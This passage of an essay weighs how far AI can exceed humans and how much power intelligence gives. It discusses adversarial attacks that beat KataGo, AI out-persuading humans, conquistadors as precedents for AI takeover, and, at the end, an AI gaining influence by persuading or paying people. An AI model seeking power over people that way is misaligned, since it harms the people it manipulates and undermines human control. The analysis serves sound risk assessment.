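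Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's achievements so far mostly belong to the lower two levels. The mathematical results of 2026 don't obviously change this. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would answer a question that people posed in terms they defined, although a proof may contain a new idea that others later use.

AlphaZero is evidence against the strongest version of the barrier. It learned human chess concepts from only the rules and its own games, so a program can form useful abstractions that nobody gave it. Lerchner's defenders can reply that people supplied the rules and had already divided chess into pieces and squares, whereas nature comes with no such labels. But in 2012, Google researchers trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond to cats. People already had that concept, but the network formed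 it from raw pixels, so whatever prevents machines from discovering new scientific concepts is unlikely to be a general inability to abstract.

A weaker version of the barrier is more plausible, in which a system trained mostly on text will rarely form new scientific concepts until it can make its own observations and run its own experiments. Genewein and colleagues themselves propose interactive learning as a possible way past the barrier, though this would slow progress to the pace of experiments.

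They also concede that the barrier might not prevent superintelligence. Even if no single system could exceed the human level, millions of fast copies working together might still far surpass what humanity can do. The copies would think entirely in human concepts, so a person could follow any one of their arguments, but no one would live long enough to follow them all.

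## How far above the best humans have machines gone?

In theory, intelligence can far exceed the human level, and in some fields machines already do. The gap can be measured most clearly in board games, because humans and machines can play each other and count the wins. Mathematics, persuasion and forecasting matter more for the future, but the size of the gap in those fields depends heavily on what researchers choose to measure.

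### Chess and Go

No human has held a higher chess rating than the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs, put the best versions of the free program Stockfish above 3,600. Taken at face value, the gap is at least 720 points:

- 10^(720 ÷ 400) = 10^1.8, so the expected odds are about 63 to 1
- 63 ÷ 64 = 98.4%, the program's expected share of the points

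Carlsen at his peak could then hope for about three draws in a hundred games.

The true gap could be larger or smaller than 720 points, because the two ratings come from different lists and strictly shouldn't be subtracted. Elo ratings only measure differences between players who have met each other, directly or through common opponents. Adding 500 points to every program on the computer list would leave all its predictions unchanged. The games that link the two lists are mostly old, because top players largely stopped playing programs in serious matches on equal terms after the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. A program's rating also depends on its hardware and thinking time. Testers often start games from set openings too, because the strongest programs would otherwise draw most of their games.

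Handicap games avoid the problem. In 2016 the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Nakamura drew three and lost one. He would have been the favourite against another grandmaster with the same head starts.

In Go the numbers are larger and even less certain. In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself, a rating of 5,185. Shin Jin-seo, the strongest human player of recent years, has a rating of about 3,850 on the website Go Ratings. That gap implies odds of about 2,000 to 1 in AlphaGo Zero's favor. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, but a player with odds of only 100 to 1 in each game would have a 37% chance of doing the same. Nobody has directly observed odds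 in the thousands, which are inferred from results along chains of intermediate opponents.

The Go program KataGo's ratings show how arbitrary these scales are. Its developers rate their best networks at around 14,000, on a scale that puts random play near zero. Subtracting Shin's 3,850 would give meaningless odds of about 10²⁵ to 1. A handicap game is again more informative. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, two extra stones and still won.

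### Superhuman players that lose to weak ones

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues describe training a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs can beat the program, but its unusual play leads KataGo to make serious blunders. A strong amateur on the team learned to play the same way and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

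Elo ratings assume that a single number can describe each player's strength. That assumption fails when players beat one another in a circle, as they do here: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of repairing the weakness, including repeated training against attackers and a different type of network. The repaired programs coped with the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat them in 78% to 91% of games.

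The attackers could practise against a fixed copy of their target as often as they liked, which ordinary opponents can't do. Professionals had studied with programs of this kind for years without exposing the weakness. KataGo is far better than people in almost every position they are likely to reach, but its ratings don't measure how well it will do against someone who searches systematically for the exceptions.

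### Mathematics

Mathematicians and machines don't play matches, so they have no ratings to compare. One source of evidence is Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, which contains research-level problems with answers a computer can check. The best AI score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

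The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch published a corrected set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems instead of 50. A wrong answer key lowers a good solver's score, so the corrections may explain part of the rise, but they can't explain most of a gain of more than 90 percentage points.

A test with a maximum score can't measure how far beyond that score a solver could go. A mathematics test that draws its problems from many branches also has no natural human score for comparison, because nobody would expect one mathematician to solve them all. A machine that does so has more breadth than any person, but each problem's author already knew the answer.

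New proofs are better evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Genewein and colleagues also list a claimed proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Their list also includes a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up computation.

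These results vary in reliability. Many of the 722 manuscripts, and the proposed proof of the conjecture, come with a version for the proof checker Lean. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without one could contain errors. A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem is worth proving.

Machines already produce mathematics far faster than even the most prolific humans. Paul Erdős, the most prolific mathematician of modern times, published about 1,500 papers over more than sixty years, and OpenAI released nearly half that number at once. It is much harder to say whether the best machine proofs are deeper than the best human ones.

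### A predicted limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that superhuman performance will stay confined to a few unusual fields. They argue that machines win so decisively at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and speed is the main thing people lack. They think most real tasks don't require long, fast calculations or very fast reactions, and that for the few that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build narrow automatic tools and stay in charge of the whole system.

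Narayanan and Kapoor's second reason is that many outcomes depend partly on chance. Some error will remain however good a forecaster or persuader is. They call this "irreducible error" and think trained people are already close to that limit in many fields.

Narayanan and Kapoor turned this into two predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress the condition about self-interest, having already dismissed an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They also admit that the predictions need to be more precise, because it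 isn't clear how much to allow for minor human failings such as limited patience.

The predictions are useful because they could turn out to be wrong, and both fields have changed a great deal since April 2025.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. As a baseline, other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political.

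The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. One group was selected through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

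| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the last row, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be chance. When the researchers estimated each persuader's ability separately, none was above the AI average.

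In the study, the AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages and delays of about human length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

They think the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much opinions moved. Thirteen group averages can't establish causation, and the handicap changed both the length and the speed of messages. But the pattern held among humans as well as machines. The number of accurate claims predicted opinion change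 less well than the total did, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the baseline, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

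Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments after a median of ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment.

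The experiment tested only written conversations between strangers, with participants who were paid to take part. It left out the advantages that a doctor has when talking to a patient, or that a friend has in person. Outside a survey, few people would sit through 14 minutes of argument from a stranger, human or not. The study shows a clear superhuman advantage in writing, which is an important medium, but it doesn't show whether that advantage extends to other media.

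### Forecasting

Forecasting is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and it has good scorekeeping. On the platform Metaculus, people and programs give probabilities for future events and get scores once the outcomes are known. The programs are mostly ordinary language models with software that guides them through research. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander tried one from the company FutureSearch. He asked whether respiratory infections such as colds would fall by half in the United States by 2040. Within two minutes the program had split the work among three helper programs and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

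In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The gap was already closing faster than that. In a tournament that ran from January to April, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to +2.37. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, they had scored 20 points below. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, these scores mean that the bots assigned the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did in 2025, and about 1% less in 2026.

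Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the bots gained more from combining their forecasts than the professionals did.

By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test no longer showed a statistically significant difference between the best AI systems and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

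Tournament wins are weaker evidence than they sound. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares them to exhibition matches, even though its author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. Earlier claims of parity often relied on asking models about events that had already happened, where the answer can leak into what the model reads. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, describes one such case, in which a model beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, but only after a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the crowd.

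Good Judgment, the company that employs the original Superforecasters, has raised other objections. Its *Not So Fast* points out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had seen, so the model may have done little more than copy them. When the Financial Times tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions, it matched the market but didn't beat it. *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also from Good Judgment, adds that Metaculus's professionals are not Superforecasters, and that no leading AI company has accepted Good Judgment's invitation to a direct contest. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but such a contest would be a fair way to settle the question.

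An AI that only copied the market couldn't make money from it. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's bets on the prediction market Kalshi, which started at $100,000, gained 6% between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Doing that means multiplying the money by an average of almost five every month, which takes very large bets relative to the money available. Newspapers don't report on the people who made such bets and lost. FutureSearch's 6% gain seems to me a more believable sign of an advantage, although three months is a short record.

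### How much room is left in forecasting

Whether AI can forecast much better than the best humans depends on how much of the remaining error comes from chance. The Brier score measures error as the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

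Suppose the favourite in a football match really has a 60% chance of winning, and a perfect forecaster knows this. The forecaster's average score will be:

(0.6 × 0.4²) + (0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.24

Perfect knowledge of the odds improves the score by only 0.01. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that the possible improvement is similarly small for most things we care about forecasting, and predicts that AI will become only slightly superhuman.

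Alexander is more hopeful about forecasting politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he estimates that, compared with always guessing 50%, prediction markets reduce error by only about 0.04 on sport, whereas Metaculus's professionals reduce it by about 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. World events are evidently more predictable than sport. But the professionals' error is already down to about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that is due to chance. If most of it is, people and machines could stay nearly tied, because both are close to the limit. If not, machines may keep improving and the near-tie may be brief, as it was in chess.

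### Whether the predictions have failed

*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. Read literally, neither has been proved false so far. AI has matched trained forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them, and many tournament questions concern things like car deliveries and company flotations rather than elections. In the persuasion test, people gave away part of a £1 bonus, which isn't acting against their own interests in the sense Narayanan and Kapoor meant. They had ruled out that kind of test a year before anyone ran this one.

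The reasoning behind the predictions has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but AI's advantage in persuasion appears to come entirely from speed. Speed matters in forecasting too. Telling the Future estimates that research and analysis that would take its author a week would take an AI half an hour. Human forecasters use judgement partly because they don't have time to look up everything that a machine can. Being able to read and write a hundred times as much as a person may help even in tasks that don't seem to involve fast calculation.

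The slowed-down AI, however, was only as persuasive, word for word, as the coached debaters. That fits the idea that the best human persuaders are near a limit on how convincing a short message can be. But the researchers used one style of prompt and today's models, so a better persuader may be possible.

In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their most important essays, and none of the titles concerns either result. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan defended a different part of the thesis. He said that many bottlenecks lie between a rise in AI's abilities and its effects on the economy and society, so the effects will take decades. This could be true even if both predictions fail.

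Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. The persuasion experiments don't contradict this, since the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use an AI's words. A canvasser who forwarded the AI's messages would presumably have done as well as the AI. But the canvasser would contribute nothing to the result, like a chess player who repeats an engine's moves. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to saying this about chess.

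### What machines still do worse

AI forecasters are weaker at conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock-market crash would change if a particular party won an election. These matter more than ordinary forecasts to anyone choosing a policy. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute's experts still thought that AI was behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. They wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than the average smart person.

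The forecasting programs also show the odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted. Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Yet Telling the Future reports that such programs sometimes can't read web pages that any person can open. They also sometimes misapply the rules of probability, give too much weight to their own reasoning, or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

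Research without a fixed question is harder still for machines. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both cases. The test covered only two papers, the judges had their own answers to compare with, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, the failure contrasts sharply with the results in mathematics, where a computer can often check whether the work is right. In open-ended research, somebody has to decide which results are worth believing and pursuing, and on this evidence people still did that better.

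## How much power does greater intelligence give?

An agent can be far more intelligent than its rivals and still lose to them, because getting its way also takes money, machines, weapons or people willing to help. A brilliant adviser locked in a room with no telephone can't affect anything outside it. To predict who would win, we also need to know how much of those other resources a given advantage in intelligence can replace. Nobody can measure this for countries or companies, but chess players can measure it in their game by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces.

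### Chess with missing pieces

In a chess game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Programs used to struggle against the best humans when giving odds. According to *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024), the best result in official matches with grandmasters at knight odds was three wins, eight draws and ten losses, by the program Komodo Dragon. Since then, the volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learns chess much as AlphaZero did, have trained versions of it specifically for odds games.

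On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played against these versions. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, and wins and draws earned prize money. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), the program started without a rook in 31 games, of which it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2,166, well above most club players. Nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, on a scale that compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, and some players lost with scores over 90%.

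Leela does even better in fast games. Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on his home computers, describes three matches against Hikaru Nakamura in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura lost a blitz match 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight. He later lost another 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook, with three minutes a game and two seconds a move. In bullet, which is faster still, he drew a match in which Leela started without its queen. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the GPT-4 period, had taken it as obvious that no computer could start without its queen and beat the human champion.

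In another test, Leela played without its queen against opponents who played without one knight. International masters and grandmasters played it more than 400 times, with three minutes a game plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only one of them, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

| What Leela gives up | Time for each player | Rating of an evenly matched human |
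| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2,600 |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | about 2,400 |
| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | about 2,900 |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | about 2,600 |

The first two rows are Kaufman's estimates, and the others come from results. Leela's ordinary rating is above 3,600, so in a slow game a knight makes up for roughly 1,000 Elo points:

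- Knight: 3,600 − 2,600 = 1,000 points, or odds of about 300 to 1
- Rook: 3,600 − 2,400 = 1,200 points, or odds of 1,000 to 1

These figures are rough, like any comparison of human and computer ratings, and the versions that give odds aren't the ones rated 3,600. Still, a large enough difference in skill makes up for a missing rook, which would be a hopeless handicap between two equal masters.

Part of that skill is specific to playing against people. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, and one of his colleagues say they train the odds versions of Leela on 100,000 to 500,000 games, in which Leela starts a piece down against networks that learned to play from human games. Leela learns how to play with less material and which moves people tend to overlook. When it searches for a move, it assumes that its opponent will keep making mistakes of that kind. It also avoids exchanging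 pieces, because being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four.

This training made a large difference. In March 2024 the general version of Leela lost 7 to 3 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds. With specialised networks, Leela later beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5 to 4.5.

Slow games still give people a chance against a chess program that starts without a knight. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former American champion, beat the program Leela 4.5 to 3.5 at these odds, with an hour a game, as VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports. He won the first two games by locking the pawns together, which creates positions that chess programs have long handled badly. Later in the match he took draws even when he was ahead, because he no longer needed to win.

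### Where chess misleads

Intelligence may give more power in chess than it does elsewhere. Both players see the whole board and the rules never change, so a program can easily practise half a million times, which nobody can do for a war or an election. The human also plays without advisers or a computer and can't leave the game. Outside chess, the side with more resources can often refuse the contest or bring in more people. Benjamin's draws show another advantage for the defender, who may only need to keep what they have.

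In other ways, chess gives intelligence less room than the real world does. A program that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move per turn. It also can't invent a new piece, hide one, or persuade an opposing piece to change sides. Inventors, spies and politicians gain most of their advantages by doing things like these.

Even in chess, skill doesn't help a player who has too few pieces. A player with only a king can't win against anyone, and a beginner who has learned the method can use a king and queen to checkmate even the best player's lone king. An agent therefore needs some minimum of resources before its intelligence gives it much power. Outside chess, that minimum depends on how easily the agent can use a few resources to gain more.

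### Why humans dominate other animals

Humans are the usual evidence that intelligence brings power. In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that people, who lack the claws, armour and venom of other animals, were able to build nuclear weapons and walk on the Moon because of their brains. On this view, an AI without hands or weapons is in the position humans were once in, so its lack of equipment is no reason to feel safe.

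In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mostly because of culture, which passes down know-how that no individual could have worked out. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate the same fern as the Yandruwandha, but despite their intelligence, they probably didn't work out the full preparation that makes it safe.

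Henrich illustrates the argument with two imaginary tribes. A Genius works out a certain invention alone with a probability of 10% in a lifetime, and a Butterfly with a probability of 0.1%. But each Genius has only one friend to learn from, while each Butterfly has ten. Anyone who has a friend with the invention has a 50% chance of learning it from that friend. If p is the share of the tribe that ends up with the invention, then:

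- Geniuses: p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p, so p is about 18%
- Butterflies: p = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − 0.5p)¹⁰, so p is about 99.9%

The Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing, but almost all of them have the invention.

Herrmann and colleagues' tests of apes and two-year-old children fit Henrich's account. The children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68% on physical tasks, while the orangutans scored 59%. On social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had shown them, the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. The comparison may favour the children, because the demonstrators were human. Older children would also do far better than the apes on physical tasks, and it is hard to say how much of that lead comes from their brains and how much from what adults teach them.

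The two explanations overlap, because learning from others is itself a mental ability and, on Legg and Hutter's definition, part of intelligence. But Yudkowsky's version leaves out the long delay, which Deutsch also stressed, between the arrival of modern brains and most inventions. Intelligence made human power possible, but most of that power came from knowledge that people accumulated later.

AI systems could have both advantages. Models that learn from human writing start with a large part of human culture, and copies can pool what they learn. In Henrich's terms, they would be a tribe of Geniuses with ten friends each. They would make discoveries a hundred times as often as the Butterflies and lose almost none of them.

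However, a lot of know-how has never been written down, such as how to keep an unreliable machine working through a production run, and an AI would have to get it from workers or from practice. Identical copies of an AI also can't learn anything from one another until their experiences differ. They share the same weaknesses too, so an attack that beats one copy of the Go program KataGo would beat them all, whereas people in a group make different mistakes.

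### A few hundred Spaniards

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, uses both conquests in *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that a group can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined.

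Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who tried to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and was heavily outnumbered. Afonso took Goa and Malacca, but he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in saying that he completed the plan by 1513.

Cortés's allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. The city of Tlaxcala had been at war with the Aztecs for decades and joined him against them. In the final siege, perhaps one soldier in fifty on his side was Spanish. This partly supports Kokotajlo's argument, because it shows that a small force that understands local quarrels can get a much larger army to fight alongside it. But the Tlaxcalans had their own aims. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520, with heavy losses, he retreated to Tlaxcala,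 and he would probably have died if its leaders had turned against him.

Disease also did much of the damage. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital between that retreat and the siege, and killed the new emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, which he wrote before reading further, Kokotajlo expected to find that disease mattered in Peru mostly by thinning the native armies and starting that war. He also guessed that steel armour had mattered most and guns least, with horses and steel weapons in between, but gave this exact order only a 20% chance of being right. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading history books had taught him a lot but hadn't changed his overall opinion.

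The Portuguese case is his best answer to the point about disease, since people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same infections as Europeans for centuries. It doesn't answer another objection, that all three cases are successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 Spaniards into Florida with similar weapons, and only four members of the expedition made it to Mexico.

The conquests are also weak evidence about intelligence, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered. Their advantages were steel, horses, ships, and experience from earlier conquests in the Caribbean, all products of accumulated knowledge. The cases do show that a small group with better knowledge can sometimes defeat a much larger society, if that society is divided and doesn't know what it is facing. Anyone who argues that humanity's numbers would keep a more capable agent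 in check therefore has to explain why humans would stay united.

### What progress needs besides thinking

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic. He borrows an idea from economics: an air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots is little use once it has run out of planes. In the same way, when intelligence becomes abundant, something else will limit progress. His list has five items:

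- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and machines run at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems, such as chaotic ones, are hard for any reasoner to predict.
- **People.** Laws, habits and fears can hold back a technology that works, as they did with nuclear power.
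- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, though not around physical laws. Clinical trials, one of his examples, are slow partly because many drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes many patients. The number of patients needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. A better drug designer would therefore also get faster trials. Even so, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years rather than a few weeks.

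A participant in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thinks this is too cautious and doubts that anyone can be confident that such bottlenecks can't be bypassed. This is a fair objection to the claim that a bottleneck is permanent. But it is equally hard to be confident that a bottleneck can be bypassed quickly, and most of the practical disagreement is about speed.

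How much more thinking speeds up progress depends on whether it can substitute for the other things progress needs, such as laboratories and materials. Let A be the amount of thinking and B the amount of everything else. Suppose progress equals whichever of A and B is smaller, just as the number of flights is limited by whichever is scarcer, pilots or planes. Then once B is the limit, a million times as much thinking adds nothing. If progress instead equals √(A × B), a million times as much thinking makes it a thousand times faster, even when B stays the same. This second formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment to some degree. Real fields probably lie somewhere between the two, and differ from one another.

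Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) applies this doubt to predictions that superhuman AIs would invent near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But the predictions also assume that a lack of able workers is the main obstacle to these technologies, and Epoch says that nobody knows whether this is true, because hardly anyone has studied how hard particular technologies are to build.

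It proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, making explicit assumptions about the AIs, and estimating the time or resources they would need. The difficulty of modelling superintelligence matters less than it seems, because if a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. Epoch knows of only one public example of such an analysis. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks.

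Rocketry shows why the second part needs separate study. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space, but the first rocket didn't get there until 41 years later. Part of the delay went to thinking, which faster minds could have done in days. The rest went to building engines, testing them, and raising money to try again when they exploded. Nobody has worked out how much of the delay each accounted for, which a forecaster of AI would need to know.

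Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the complexity of real-world problems limits what intelligence can achieve. So many factors affect one another that no physical computer could evaluate all the possible outcomes. If so, an agent can't simply calculate the best way to reach a goal, and has to gather some of its data by trying things in the world.

That is a good argument against a machine that plans everything in advance, but not against a powerful one. People can't evaluate all the outcomes either, yet they have transformed the planet. Heylighen thinks that language models avoid the problem by absorbing a sense of what is relevant from human writing. This sense is likely to be least reliable in situations nobody has written about, where an AI would need new data as much as people do.

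Katja Grace is more sceptical about the returns to intelligence. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she argues that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence, and that for many tasks there may be little room to improve on human performance. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks people with good tools might compete well against AI agents. She also thinks an AI would need people to trust it before it could do much.

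Data on people give her some support. A 2007 review of long-term studies by the sociologist Tarmo Strenze found a correlation of only about 0.2 between test scores in youth and later income, which means the scores account for around 4% of the variation in income. But these studies compare people within the human range, where nobody thinks a hundred times faster than anyone else or can make copies of themselves, so they are weak evidence about what happens far outside it.

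The returns to greater intelligence also vary from task to task. Second Thoughts points out that a crane operator can't work faster than the crane. In a complicated project, by contrast, advantages at each step multiply. Second Thoughts leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The answer depends on how often human researchers miss breakthroughs that were already possible with the data they had.

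### Copies, speed and hands

The usual reply to these doubts is that an AI's advantage would not be intelligence alone. Amodei imagines millions of copies that think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. Even a million copies at 10 times human speed would do a lot of thinking, since they could work all 8,766 hours of the year and a human researcher works about 1,800:

- 1,000,000 × 10 × (8,766 ÷ 1,800) = about 49 million researcher-years in one year

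The world has roughly 9 million full-time researchers, so total research effort would be more than six times what it is now. Under the square-root formula, progress would be about 2.5 times as fast, or about 23 times as fast with a hundred million copies. Under the other formula, progress might not speed up at all. Second Thoughts also leaves open how much a million Einsteins would achieve on one project, because they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

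Speed matters more in a contest than in research. The players in Jerusalem had around 25 times as long for each game as blitz players, and the extra time gave the human side the equivalent of 500 to 600 rating points. People facing an AI that thinks 100 times as fast would in effect be playing blitz whenever events moved quickly. They would regain part of the benefit of a slow game if they could slow events down, for instance by requiring a month's notice before an important decision takes effect.

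Robots would remove the need for human hands, but somebody has to build them first. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using buildings and machines worth about $5.4 trillion. At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own value, even if they made nothing but more factories. Going from 100,000 robots to 8 billion, one for each person, takes just over 16 doublings:

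| Time for the number of robots to double | Time to reach 8 billion |
| --- | --- |
| 2 years | about 33 years |
| 1 year | about 16 years |
| 1 month | about 16 months |

Better designs could shorten the doubling time. Fruit fly populations can double in days, so some physical things can multiply that fast. But Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about machines, which, unlike flies, would require mining copper and making computer chips.

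Until there are enough robots, an AI can work through people. It could persuade some of them, though the persuasive effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months. Paying them may be more dependable, because someone who takes a job needn't agree with the employer or even know who it is. FutureSearch's forecasting program has already made a modest profit by betting, and a more capable one could presumably earn much more.

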